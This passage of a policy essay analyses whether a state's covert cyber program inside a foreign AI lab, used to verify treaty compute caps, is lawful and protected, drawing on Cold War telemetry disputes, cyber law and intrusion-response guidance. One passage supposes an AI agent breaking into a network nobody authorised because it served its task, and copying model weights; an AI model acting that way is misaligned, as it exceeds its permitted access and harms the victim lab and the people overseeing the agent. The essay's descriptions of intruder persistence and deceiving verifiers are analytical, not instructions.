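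The United Kingdom doesn't accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, which requires coercion. Copying logs doesn't force B to do anything, so on the British view A's program would satisfy the lawfulness condition even more easily, and B would need another reason why the eviction wasn't a breach.

The United States has avoided a clear position. In 2021 it said only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances". The status of an eviction therefore remains open until Washington commits itself, and its answer would be tempted to depend on whether China had hacked an American laboratory or the reverse. The paradox in Kurosaki's title is that the legal positions leaving American and British intelligence agencies free to enter foreign networks also leave American and British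 AI laboratories without a clear legal complaint when someone enters theirs.

China has the opposite difficulty. Kurosaki points out that Beijing has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015 while denying the intrusions that other governments attribute to it. If a Chinese laboratory evicted an American program, Beijing could say that the program had always been unlawful under its stated position. But it could not complain about an American laboratory evicting a Chinese program without admitting to a break-in that its own doctrine condemns. If both governments keep to their public positions, the lawfulness condition would protect Chinese laboratories better than American ones.

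Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position, and cites work by Patrick Terry and by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias in support. He acknowledges that counting states isn't enough, since a custom needs consistent practice and a belief among the states most affected that the law requires it. Those states include the ones most capable of hacking, which have kept doing it. Kurosaki answers that a state that breaks a rule and denies having done so leaves the rule intact, as the International Court of Justice reasoned in its Nicaragua judgment. That answer is fair, but it applies only if the rule already exists.

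The treaty wording also favours A, because the condition refers to "generally recognized" principles. A could argue that a rule that Britain rejects and the United States won't endorse is not generally recognized. Many lawyers also hold that espionage in itself doesn't violate international law. Kurosaki believes that the African and Austrian statements are eroding this view, but doesn't claim they have replaced it. For now, B would be unwise to rest its case on the lawfulness condition alone.

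The condition also does little to distinguish verification from theft. Copying model weights leaves the laboratory's computers working normally, so Kurosaki concludes that the effects-based view offers no protection against it. He finds it even harder to identify a violation under the British approach, because the theft doesn't compel the victim's government to change any decision. He mentions a narrower proposal by the scholar Chircop, under which any harm that is more than trivial would be a violation. A government could then cite its export controls on model weights as evidence that it doesn't consider their loss trivial. Under the effects-based and British views, though, a program that stole the weights might be no more unlawful than one that read the logs. B would then have to argue that a program used for stealing isn't a means of verification.

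If A's program was lawful and counted as NTM, B would have few legal excuses. International law lets a state take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, only in response to another state's breach, and A would have committed none. B could plead necessity, but that requires a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki doubts that a hidden compromise would often meet that standard, because its effects may not appear for a long time.

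Lawfulness also affects how A can use its findings. Under Article IV(37) of *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a state may use information from NTM to support a request for an on-site inspection if it gathered the information in a way consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. Suppose an AI treaty had the same rule and A's stolen logs showed a run far above the cap. B could try to block the inspection by arguing that A's hacking was unlawful, and the parties would have to settle that question before they addressed the run itself.

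If the treaty lists "cyber" among NTM, B's case is weaker even on the French view, because B will have agreed to some break-ins in advance.

### Taps, bugs and silence

During the Cold War, spies on both sides placed surveillance devices inside the other's territory or on its equipment. What happened to those devices might show how the two governments understood their promise not to interfere with verification. In the early 1970s, US Navy divers attached a recording device to a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Pacific coast. Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, sold the secret to Moscow in 1980, and the Soviets removed the device. By published accounts, the CIA also tapped a buried cable near Moscow that served a nuclear weapons research institute, until the tap stopped working in the mid-1980s. In 1984, American specialists found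 Soviet bugs inside typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow and took them out of service.

The Interim Agreement had expired in 1977, as Krepon notes, but the ABM Treaty was in force from October 1972 to June 2002, according to NTI. Both governments therefore had to avoid interfering with each other's verification when they dealt with these devices. Neither appears to have claimed in public that removing one breached the treaty. Each seems to have regarded finding the other's bugs as ordinary counterintelligence.

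In a more recent case, investigators found in 2020 that hackers had entered US government networks through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. American and British authorities attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which Moscow denied. New START was in force at the time and had its own ban on interfering with verification. American agencies worked to evict the intruders, and there is no public sign that Russia called this a violation of the treaty.

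This is weak evidence for B. Russia could hardly complain about the eviction of hackers it denied sending, and the CIA had the same problem with its cable tap. During the Cold War, a government could also have complained through the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private, so the absence of a public complaint doesn't prove that nobody made one. Most of the devices also had little to do with arms control. The bugged typewriters let Moscow read embassy correspondence, which wouldn't have helped it check compliance with a limit on missile defences. The tap near the weapons institute is the best parallel to A's program because it might have picked up something relevant to a treaty, but no public record shows that the CIA installed it for that purpose.

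The silence therefore has several possible explanations. Both governments may have thought that removing a bug was allowed, that a bug was never NTM, or that complaining would do them more harm than losing the bug. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice helps to interpret a treaty when it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Two governments that each keep quiet about their own secret operations haven't established that agreement.

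This history still gives B a modest argument. Over the thirty years of the ABM Treaty, neither side is known to have left a bug in place because it thought the treaty required it to. A would answer that no treaty in those years listed bugs among the protected means of verification. If an AI treaty listed "cyber", A could admit to its program without admitting to anything illegal, and would have less reason to keep quiet when B deleted it.

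## The dispute over encrypted missile telemetry

Neither superpower seems to have complained in public when the other removed its bugs, but they argued for more than a decade about the radio signals from missile tests. Encrypting those signals protected military secrets but also stopped the other side from reading data it used to verify treaty limits. This is the closest precedent in nuclear arms control for the dispute A and B would have over the laboratory.

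### What a missile sends home

During a test flight, instruments aboard a missile measure its performance, and a transmitter radios the readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a newsletter critical of the Reagan administration's case against Moscow, describes 40 to 60 channels of data, such as acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of warheads. By combining channels, American analysts could work out a missile's launch weight and its throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of the warheads and related equipment it can carry. Both are hard to determine from satellite photographs.

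Anyone with a good enough receiver in range could pick up the signals. The United States listened from outside the Soviet Union, using ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites. Early in 1979 it lost its stations in Iran, which had monitored Soviet tests around the clock. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, Aviation Week, 1979), the Carter administration hoped to fill the gap with U-2 spy planes flying near the Soviet border, although their antennas were much less sensitive.

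Both sides also had reasons to encrypt that had nothing to do with cheating. Telemetry can show how accurate a missile is, which an enemy would want to know. SALT II, the 1979 treaty at the centre of the dispute, didn't limit accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States encrypted data from tests of some shorter-range missiles and one intercontinental missile.

A state could also avoid broadcasting the data. The United States used recoverable capsules to collect some readings during re-entry, when the heat made radio transmission impossible. Robinson reported that the Soviet Union was developing a recorder, which American officials called "a tape bucket", that would parachute to earth after the test. A laboratory that disconnects its training cluster from the internet similarly leaves outsiders much less to collect.

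### What SALT II allowed

The dispute began under the 1972 agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) describes a charge that the Soviet Union had breached the Interim Agreement's concealment ban by encrypting data from tests of its SS-20 missile. According to Robinson, the Soviet Union stopped encrypting for a time when the United States raised the issue in the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States held that neither side could conceal more than it had when it signed SALT I. Applied to a computer network, that rule would limit security to its level when the treaty was signed.

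During the SALT II negotiations, the CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption, while many in the American delegation preferred a looser rule. President Jimmy Carter decided against a complete ban, which would have restricted American tests too. The Federation of American Scientists says American negotiators hesitated to discuss telemetry in detail because doing so might reveal what the United States could intercept. Soviet negotiators suspected that Washington was using verification as a pretext for collecting military secrets.

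Article XV of SALT II (1979) repeats the three paragraphs of 1972, and the parties attached several statements on how to read them. The compromise is in the Second Common Understanding, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Each party is "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information" in its tests, expressly including encryption. But neither party may "engage in deliberate denial of telemetric information", by encryption or otherwise, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

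The same encryption could be lawful or unlawful depending on what the other side needed to know, which the treaty didn't list.

The parties also chose to treat encryption as concealment. The Second Common Understanding rests on the concealment ban in paragraph 3 of Article XV, not the non-interference duty in paragraph 2. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* later argued that encryption was interference, just like jamming a satellite. The text doesn't support that argument well, because a party that encrypts its own signal leaves the other side's antenna working. B could make the same point about a patch, but hardly about deleting A's program.

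B would also cite the First Agreed Statement, which defines deliberate concealment as "measures carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". B's engineers meant to fix a flaw and didn't know that anyone was verifying anything. SALT II anticipated such accidents in Article XVII, which sent questions of "unintended impeding" to the Standing Consultative Commission, along with questions of unintended interference, which the ABM Treaty had already mentioned.

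A would answer that under the Second Common Understanding, all that matters is whether a party deliberately denied information and whether the denial impeded verification. Soviet engineers encrypted their signals against every possible listener, but under SALT II that didn't settle whether they had broken the rule. On A's reading, a patch that shuts out everyone could still be a breach if it shuts out A. Both arguments are compatible with the two statements, though B's fits the agreed definition better.

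### Two ways the rule went in circles

Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American delegation, thought his side had conceded too much. In an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called the bargain of December 1978 a "Catch 22". The Soviet negotiators promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to accept provisions covering the information the Americans wanted. Rowny had wanted no encryption at all and considered the promise meaningless.

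That was too harsh, because SALT II did limit launch weight and throw-weight, so the promise covered at least some channels. But he was right that the rule entitles a verifier only to data about what the treaty limits. If an AI treaty capped only the computation used for training, B could hide everything that had no bearing on that figure, including what the finished model could do.

The second problem was that the United States couldn't show that encryption impeded verification without saying which channels it needed, which would reveal part of how it analysed Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union couldn't necessarily work out which channels these were, because a channel could matter even if the treaty never mentioned what it measured. For example, an official told Robinson that without data on fuel flow it would be hard to calculate a missile's throw-weight, launch weight or range.

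By protesting only about codes it couldn't read, Washington might also show the Soviet Union which ones to keep using. The Heritage Foundation reported that American analysts eventually decoded the SS-20 data, while Robinson's official described a later one-time code as nearly impossible to break.

The Carter administration partly got around this by objecting to particular tests. On July 29 and December 21, 1978, the Soviet Union heavily encrypted data from tests of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, including information that would have helped determine the missile's throw-weight. On December 23, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that encryption like that of July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko didn't contradict him, according to the *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly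 Dobrynin, later accepted a note making the same point about both tests.

The two governments now had two examples of forbidden encryption, without Washington having to list its channels. But they had not agreed on how much encryption short of those examples would be acceptable. A staff report accompanying the treaty, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said there were "no agreed criteria" for deciding when a denial of telemetry could impede verification. Paul Warnke, one of the chief American negotiators, was comfortable with that. He expected the United States to notice quickly if the Soviet Union hid something important, and to raise it in the commission.

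### Charges, replies and the end of SALT II

The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would observe it. From 1981 the Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much of the data from tests of its new missiles; estimates range from 30 to 98 percent. The Reagan administration raised the matter only in 1983. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the administration had reportedly hesitated because a complaint might lend legitimacy to a treaty it didn't want to ratify.

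In January 1984 the White House told Congress that Soviet encryption violated SALT II (White House, 1984). A presidential directive the following year, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985), reaffirmed the 1984 conclusion that encryption had broken a legal obligation before 1981 and had violated a political commitment to observe the treaty since 1982.

The Soviet Union replied that its encryption didn't impede verification. Officials privately told the Federation of American Scientists that Moscow had offered to discuss the subject if Washington said which channels it needed. Washington answered that the Soviets already knew and that there was nothing more to discuss.

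The federation thought the American charge was probably justified, but that Washington should have named the channels. If the Soviet Union was already blocking them, it evidently knew they were important, so naming them would do little further harm. This argument is persuasive for channels the Soviet Union had singled out, but less so if it was encrypting nearly everything, as some estimates suggested, because a short list would then have shown which few channels the Americans depended on. B could put A in the same position by asking which program was A's and what it needed to read.

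The 1985 directive shows another difficulty in proving the charge. In it, the United States found that encryption during tests of a new missile, the SS-25, deliberately impeded verification. It also found that if the SS-25 was merely an updated older missile, as Moscow claimed, its warhead was too light for its throw-weight under SALT II's rules. So American analysts had learned a good deal about the missile's throw-weight despite the encryption. Both findings can be true, since a measure can hinder verification without preventing it. But the Soviet Union could fairly have asked what the United States had been unable to check.

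Some findings were too sensitive to argue about openly. The directive put its finding on the throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile in a separate annex. Gertz (1986), relying on unnamed sources, wrote that the administration left a violation of this kind out of a public report because sensitive equipment had been used to detect it. If that is right, the United States chose to protect its source rather than make the charge in public.

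SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the United States had ratified it. In December, Reagan chose to keep observing it while accusing Moscow of nine violations of arms control agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires on Dec. 31*. The new charge was that the Soviet Union was hiding which missile belonged to which launcher during tests.

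Reagan changed course on May 27, 1986, mainly because of what he saw as a pattern of Soviet violations, as he explained in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987). He listed four violations of SALT II, including encryption, the SS-25, and having too many missiles and bombers. At Soviet request, the commission held a special session on the decision in July. The United States proposed that both countries show restraint until they had a new treaty, and Reagan described the Soviet response as negative. On November 28 the United States exceeded the SALT II limits by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

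Reagan wrote that Soviet encryption and concealment had damaged the political confidence needed for new treaties. SALT II's vague wording made this worse, because the parties could disagree about "impedes" indefinitely without either having to concede anything. Still, encryption didn't end SALT II by itself, and Reagan's distrust of the treaty predated the charges.

### A ban and an exchange of recordings

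In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists suggested banning all telemetry encryption and other ways of denying telemetry, though it admitted that both countries' armed forces would hate the idea. START I came close to such a ban seven years later.

Under Article X of START I, a party testing a long-range missile had to broadcast all telemetry from onboard measurements. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a recoverable capsule. After the test, it had to hand over recordings of the broadcast and data to help the other side interpret them. The treaty exempted a limited number of tests, and the testing party still chose what its instruments would measure.

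These rules removed both of the earlier problems. Neither side had to prove that encryption impeded verification, since encrypting was itself a breach, or name the channels it needed, since it was entitled to all of them. The rules also required each side to give up some secrets that had nothing to do with the treaty's limits. The two governments could accept this because it applied equally to both and because they trusted each other more by the end of the Cold War.

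New START dropped the general ban on encryption and cut the exchange of telemetry to at most five launches a year, with the testing side choosing which ones. The treaty didn't limit throw-weight, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile, so neither side needed telemetry to verify the treaty's limits. The exchange was mainly a gesture of openness. The United States stopped providing its data in 2023 after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

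### Where patching differs

Encryption and patching are both ordinary security measures that shut out a verifier along with everyone else. But unlike a ban on encryption in missile tests, a ban on patching would not be a tolerable solution.

A missile under test was already broadcasting its data. A ban on encryption required its owner to keep the broadcast readable, and exposed only what was in the signal. Under SALT II, the owner could also encrypt the channels on accuracy while leaving those on fuel flow open. A patch, by contrast, blocks a way into a private system, and B usually can't leave a flaw open only for reading logs. An intruder who gets in through it may be able to move to other machines, change files or plant more programs.

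The information at risk is different too. A foreign analyst who read all the telemetry from an SS-18 would learn a great deal about the missile, but building one would still take factories, materials and years of work. Model weights may sit on the same network as the logs that A wants to read, and an intruder who copied them would need only suitable chips to run the model.

Far more people can exploit a software flaw than could collect telemetry from a Soviet missile test. Intercepting missile signals took specialised receivers in the right places, which in practice limited it to a few governments. The Soviet Union could therefore drop its encryption knowing roughly who would be listening, but B would not know who might break into a server it left unpatched.

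These differences weaken A's argument that B should tolerate an unpatched flaw because the superpowers once tolerated unencrypted broadcasts. They don't weaken the case for exchanging records, because B could give A copies of its training logs and still patch every flaw. But START I also required the missile to broadcast unencrypted, so American analysts could compare a Soviet recording with the signal they had picked up themselves. That safeguard would be missing here. A would need another independent way to detect false logs, and it may have planted its program for that reason.

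## From detecting an intruder to answering a complaint

A's program could catch false logs only while nobody at the laboratory noticed it. Once someone does, the matter may go from the laboratory's engineers to two foreign ministries within days, and each government's case will depend partly on what the engineers knew when they acted.

### An alert on a screen

Engineers usually start by noticing something odd, such as a server sending out more data than usual at night, before they know whether a foreign spy is involved. Such anomalies can be harmless, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on handling intrusions, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). There are usually so many that software has to filter them before anyone looks. The engineers then decide whether what remains meets their organization's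 criteria for an incident.

Part of NIST's definition of an incident, taken from a 2014 US law on federal computer security, covers events that endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". A's lawyers might argue that if a treaty authorizes cyber collection, A had lawful authority and B's engineers had no incident to respond to. B's lawyers would answer that the phrase, in an American statute, means authority under American law. The engineers couldn't have applied A's exception anyway, because nobody had told them whose program it was.

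NIST advises teams to prioritize incidents by how critical the affected machine is, how far the intruder has got and who the intruder seems to be, rather than handling them in the order they arrive. A program on the training cluster would rank near the top of any laboratory's list, so B's engineers will probably react fastest where A can verify the most.

### Verifier, thief or stray agent

The engineers may not find out who the intruder is, and a recent campaign by state hackers shows why. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and 22 other agencies from 13 countries, describes intruders whom security companies call Salt Typhoon, among other names. The agencies say they have been active since at least 2021 and feed Chinese intelligence information obtained largely by taking over telecommunications companies'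 routers.

Salt Typhoon's operators hid their origin in several ways. Some of their methods made their activity appear in the victim's logs as if it came from inside the victim's network. They also deleted logs or switched logging off, and they worked through rented servers and hijacked routers. The agencies link the campaign to at least three private Chinese companies that serve several military and civilian intelligence units. So a defender who traces an intrusion to one of these companies still has to work out which customer wanted the data and why.

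The intruder's behaviour may not reveal its purpose either. In one case that NSA and its partners describe, the intruders set a router to record traffic to the server that checks administrators' passwords, and the defenders stopped them before they could do anything else. A thief seeking model weights and a verifier seeking training logs would both want those passwords, so their intrusions would look the same at that stage.

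In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, foresaw this problem for treaties that limit cyber weapons. They argued that a state that finds an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell compliance monitoring from unrelated espionage or preparation for an attack. They feared that the victim would escalate, which is a stronger response than deleting the program and changing some passwords.

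Even if B correctly identified A's intelligence service as the intruder, B might not know whether the service was verifying compliance with the treaty, because A's officials can change a program's task without changing anything B's engineers could see.

An intrusion could also come from an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agent might break into a computer that nobody told it to enter because doing so helps with the task. Suppose a company in A runs such an agent and it gets into B's laboratory network. The traffic leads back to A, though no official there knows about the intrusion. The MIRI draft protects only capabilities that parties employ for verification, so it wouldn't protect this agent. But B can't tell from its own network whether A's government sent the agent.

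The case would be harder to judge if A's intelligence service had sent the agent to read the logs and the agent had also copied part of the model. A could truthfully say that it had used the agent only for verification, and B that it had expelled an agent that was stealing its model.

### Getting everything out at once

NIST calls eviction "eradication", which includes deleting the intruder's software, disabling the accounts it has taken over and fixing every flaw it exploited. NIST therefore treats eviction and patching as parts of one standard procedure, and anyone who complained about the eviction alone would be objecting to half of it.

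The engineers need to know how far the intruder has spread before they remove anything. Salt Typhoon's operators kept several ways back into each network. They opened extra ports on routers, added their own addresses to the lists of permitted ones, installed their own login keys and built channels that blended in with ordinary traffic. They also ran tools in an isolated part of the router's software that owners rarely monitored.

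NSA and its partners say that defenders may need to map all of this before removing everything at once. If they close one entrance early, the intruder may notice and secure access elsewhere, including in other organizations' networks. The agencies also warn that these intruders often break into mail servers and administrators' computers to check whether they have been detected, so defenders should keep their plans from the intruder.

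A competent eviction is therefore secret, takes preparation and happens suddenly. It would probably look much the same as an attempt by B's government to blind a verifier before a violation.

After the eviction, the engineers rebuild systems from clean backups and change passwords. NIST says they may have to replace the hardware of every compromised machine if the intruder was very skilled and they never learned all its methods.

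Many evictions probably fail, at least at first. In May 2021, about five months after investigators discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was still publishing advice on how to remove the hackers. Goldstein (2021), in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, described the aim as reducing the likelihood that the intruder keeps a foothold, but did not promise removal. In *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), CISA announced free software for planning evictions and said it addressed "a critical gap" in defenders' understanding. Jermaine Roebuck, who oversees threat hunting at CISA, told the trade publication MeriTalk that organizations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

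None of this gives a failure rate for evictions, and one would be difficult to calculate because an organization that missed part of an intrusion would count its eviction as a success. NIST warns that a superficial search can let an intrusion continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked.

A may also choose not to complain if B's eviction fails. If A still has a working program on a second server, complaining about losing the one on the first would prompt B to search again.

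CISA's planning software, the *Eviction Strategies Tool*, also shows that an eviction depends little on the intruder's identity. It assembles a plan from a database of defensive steps matched to the techniques an intruder used, so a defender would get much the same plan for A's verifier as for a criminal gang using the same techniques.

### Seven things B might do

Eviction is only one way B could cut off or corrupt A's view. The table compares seven acts under the non-interference duty and the concealment ban, with both read in their ordinary sense.

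| Defensive act | What the defender knows | General or targeted | Closer to interference, concealment or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine patch | That a flaw exists, but usually not whether anyone is using it | General | Neither |
| Changing all credentials | At most, that someone may have stolen some of them | General | Neither |
| Evicting a known foreign service | That an intruder is present and which state probably sent it, but perhaps not why | Targeted | Interference |
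| Disconnecting a whole laboratory from the internet | That this will cut off remote access for everyone outside | General | Concealment if the aim is to block verification, otherwise neither |
| Evicting just before a suspected violation | That an intruder is present; managers may also know what is about to start | Targeted | Interference, and also concealment if the timing was deliberate |
| Leaving the intruder in place and feeding it false data | That an intruder is present and roughly what it wants to read | Targeted | Concealment |
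| Attacking the intruder's own servers | Where the intruder's commands seem to come from | Targeted | Interference |

Some of these classifications depend on facts that A can't observe. Changing every password is a general precaution if the laboratory does it on a schedule, but it is part of an eviction if the engineers do it because they found A's program.

Disconnecting the laboratory leaves A's program untouched. The program may keep collecting logs, but it can no longer send them, much as a satellite might keep photographing a site after a new roof has hidden it. B could have a strong reason to disconnect, since an intruder who copies the model weights needs a way to get them out. But disconnecting would block all of A's remote collection from the laboratory for as long as it stayed offline, while a patch closes only one way in.

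The timing of an eviction is weaker evidence of bad faith than it might appear. Engineers often have to map the whole intrusion before they can remove it, so the date depends on how long that takes. A laboratory also has an innocent reason to remove intruders from its cluster before a large training run, because the run is expensive and the finished model will be worth stealing. If B expelled A's program two days before a big run, A would be right to worry but would need other evidence that the run was illegal.

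For A, false data is probably the worst of the seven. A's service would know if it had been evicted, but if it were deceived it might report for months that B was complying. B could deceive it without touching A's program. Supplying false data also resembles an accepted security practice. NIST notes that some organizations redirect an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated copy of part of their system, to watch what it does and gather evidence. It advises them to consult their lawyers first and warns that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems meanwhile. A sandbox on a training cluster would need some logs in it to look real, and if A's program copied them, B would have misled a verifier while following that practice. B would therefore have to be careful about what it put in the logs, if it used a sandbox at all.

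Attacking the intruder's servers is the response closest to blinding a satellite, and also the easiest to aim at the wrong target. Salt Typhoon worked partly through hijacked routers, so a defender who struck back at the apparent source might damage an uninvolved company's equipment. American law generally forbids private firms to break into other people's computers, even in self-defence. A lawful attack of this kind from the United States would therefore normally come from the government, and A could easily show that the state was responsible.

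### When the program goes silent

A's analysts see only that the reports have stopped. The engineers may have evicted the program, moved the training run to other machines, or wiped the server for an unrelated reason. A patch won't necessarily stop a program that is already inside from reporting, but it may close the route A's operators would have used to get back in after the next restart.

AI makes an accidental loss of access more likely. A careful intelligence service prefers flaws that nobody else knows about, since no patch exists for them. If B's laboratory uses an AI system to check its software for flaws, the system may report the one A is using along with hundreds of others. The engineers would then fix them all without having seen A's program or having any reason to think a foreign government was using one of the flaws. The same thing could happen at the company that makes the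 software.

This would threaten some intruders more than others. According to NSA and its partners, Salt Typhoon had considerable success with publicly known flaws, including one from 2018, and investigators hadn't seen it use any secret ones. Those intruders benefited from slow patching, so finding new flaws faster wouldn't have removed them, but software that promptly installed existing patches might have. An intelligence service that had hidden a program in a leading laboratory would more likely depend on a secret flaw, making it more exposed to AI-assisted searches.

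Eviction may also be automatic. NIST suggests that organizations consider setting up their software to perform some eradication steps without waiting for a person, or authorizing outside companies to perform them. B's software could then delete A's program because it resembled an entry in a database, without anyone deciding to remove A's verifier. A could correctly argue that B installed the software deliberately, but B did so to stop intruders in general. If intention matters under the treaty, A would have a hard time showing that B intended to remove its verifier.

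### What A must reveal to complain

To accuse B of interfering, A has to admit that it had something in B's laboratory. Few governments would want to put that in writing, and doing so could also make A's tools less useful. NIST observes that when defenders share ways of detecting an intrusion, attackers get less out of their tools and have to spend more to replace them. For Salt Typhoon, the agencies published a downloadable list of the traces the intruders leave. If A described its program well enough for B to recognize it, B could circulate a similar list. A might then lose the use of that program in every network where it had installed it, including many unrelated to AI.

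A would also have to show that the program's purpose was verification. It could produce the logs the program had copied, but they would prove only that the program read logs, not that it did nothing else. Better proof would require A to hand over the program's code and its operators' orders. In the telemetry dispute, Washington refused a smaller demand, which was to name the channels it needed.

Borghard and Lonergan point out that a state alleging a violation must also convince the treaty's other parties, and that states differ in their ability to trace intrusions. A third government asked to judge between A and B might be unable to check either account independently. B could also question whether the program was A's. If news of the eviction had leaked, any state could claim that the program had been its verifier, and A could prove ownership only by giving details that an outsider wouldn't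 know.

The MIRI draft makes it harder for A to reveal such details in confidence. Under Article XI, a party that complains must share its concern with the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to be able to trust the Technical Body with sensitive information, but it must share what it receives with the United States and China. If B is either country, B will learn whatever A reveals about its methods.

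Diplomats also have little experience of such complaints. Broeders and Kavanagh (2023), in *Shades of Grey*, a policy brief for an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, found that international negotiations on state conduct in cyberspace generally leave out intelligence operations. When governments condemn a particular intrusion, they rarely specify which legal principle or norm it violated. Broeders and Kavanagh attribute this partly to the contested view that spying is lawful. Unlike the governments they describe, which were complaining about break-ins, A would be complaining about being expelled.

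A has a less revealing option. Article XI also lets a party raise concerns about "ambiguous situations", so A could ask what was running in the laboratory that week without mentioning the program. B's officials might guess why A was asking, but A would have admitted nothing. However, A would give up its claim that the eviction was itself a breach.

Most governments in A's position would probably choose this route. If so, states would rarely enforce a duty to tolerate cyber collection, and the duty would mainly affect defenders who took it seriously enough to leave an intruder alone.

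### Five days to answer

Suppose A complains openly anyway, at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, B must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours, by 9 p.m. on Tuesday, and provide clarification within five days. If the five days also run from the complaint, which seems the most natural reading, the clarification is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a reply. They shortened the period because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

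The acknowledgement is easy, since it only has to confirm that B received the message. The clarification is much harder. B has to ask every laboratory unless A names the one concerned, and naming it would show B where to look for anything A left behind. Even then, the laboratory may still be investigating. The investigations behind the Salt Typhoon advisory covered several countries and ran through July 2025, yet the agencies still described how the intruders first got into networks as "a critical information gap" (CISA, 2025). By Saturday, B could probably say what its engineers had done, but perhaps not whom they had expelled.

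A full answer might also help the intruder. Salt Typhoon's operators read their victims' mail to learn whether anyone had noticed them. A treaty complaint would let A ask B directly what it had found, and B would have to reply by a deadline. If B wrote that its engineers had removed one program from one server, A would learn that they had missed any others. B therefore has a legitimate reason to be vague, but A, which has just lost its view of the training run, might well interpret a vague answer as a sign of guilt.

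Good records would help B answer a complaint. NIST advises organizations to record what they do during an investigation and to protect the records from tampering. If the laboratory's records showed an alert, a declared incident and then the usual steps in order, they would be good evidence that nobody was trying to obstruct verification. But as NIST notes, such records can contain details of the flaws that intruders exploited. B would not want to send those details to the government it suspected of exploiting the flaws, whether directly or through the Coalition Technical Body.

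The deadline may be too short for B's investigators, but it is rather long from A's point of view. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's cap on a training run. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would take less than three hours. With that many chips, B could use about forty times the permitted computation before its answer was due.

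But A is unlikely to miss a data centre of that size. A smaller, undeclared site is a greater risk. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that intelligence services could find a cluster of 1,000 chips. Such a cluster would need nearly twelve days to reach the cap, so an honest answer on the fifth day would still leave time to stop the run. A cluster of around 2,300 chips or more could reach the cap before the answer arrived.

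If A isn't satisfied with B's answer, it may ask the Executive Council for help. The Council can have the agency gather more documents, hold closed technical sessions or recommend a way to settle the matter. A can also request a challenge inspection, but that requires credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the loss of a spy program isn't evidence of such activities.

Scher and colleagues hope that the short timetable will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they resort to sabotage or force. But the draft sets deadlines only for B's acknowledgement and clarification. The Council has no deadline, and because it acts by consensus, it may never rule. If A doesn't believe B's clarification, it could be left waiting after Saturday morning with no deadline for a better answer.

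### Whether the company's act is B's

The general law of state responsibility determines whether B can defend itself by saying that the engineers work for a private company. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001, and courts treat many of them as customary law. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

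A's case is easier if B's government owns the laboratory, but ownership doesn't guarantee success, because a state-owned company can still act on its own account. If the laboratory is private, A would have to show that B instructed or controlled this particular eviction. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but held that their abuses could be attributed to the United States only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, a research grant or a general licence to train models would not make B responsible for the security team's eviction of the intruder.

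Official advice is unlikely to meet the standard either. The agencies behind the Salt Typhoon advisory "strongly urge" defenders to hunt for intruders, but this is general advice to an industry rather than an instruction to one company. Governments sometimes go further. The same agencies say that their eviction measures may change as "ongoing coordinated operations dictate", which suggests that they plan some responses jointly. If B's security service told the laboratory about the program, supplied the tools to remove it and decided when to use them, the eviction would very likely be B's act.

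A warning alone falls in between. NIST expects organizations to learn of some incidents from third parties, and a laboratory that gets a call from its government will usually act on it. If the caller only describes the intrusion and lets the laboratory decide how to respond, B probably isn't responsible for what the laboratory does.

If B passed a law requiring laboratories to expel intruders, A could argue that passing the law broke B's promise. Companies that obey a general law aren't thereby acting on the state's instructions, but the law itself is an act of the state, so A's argument wouldn't depend on what the engineers did.

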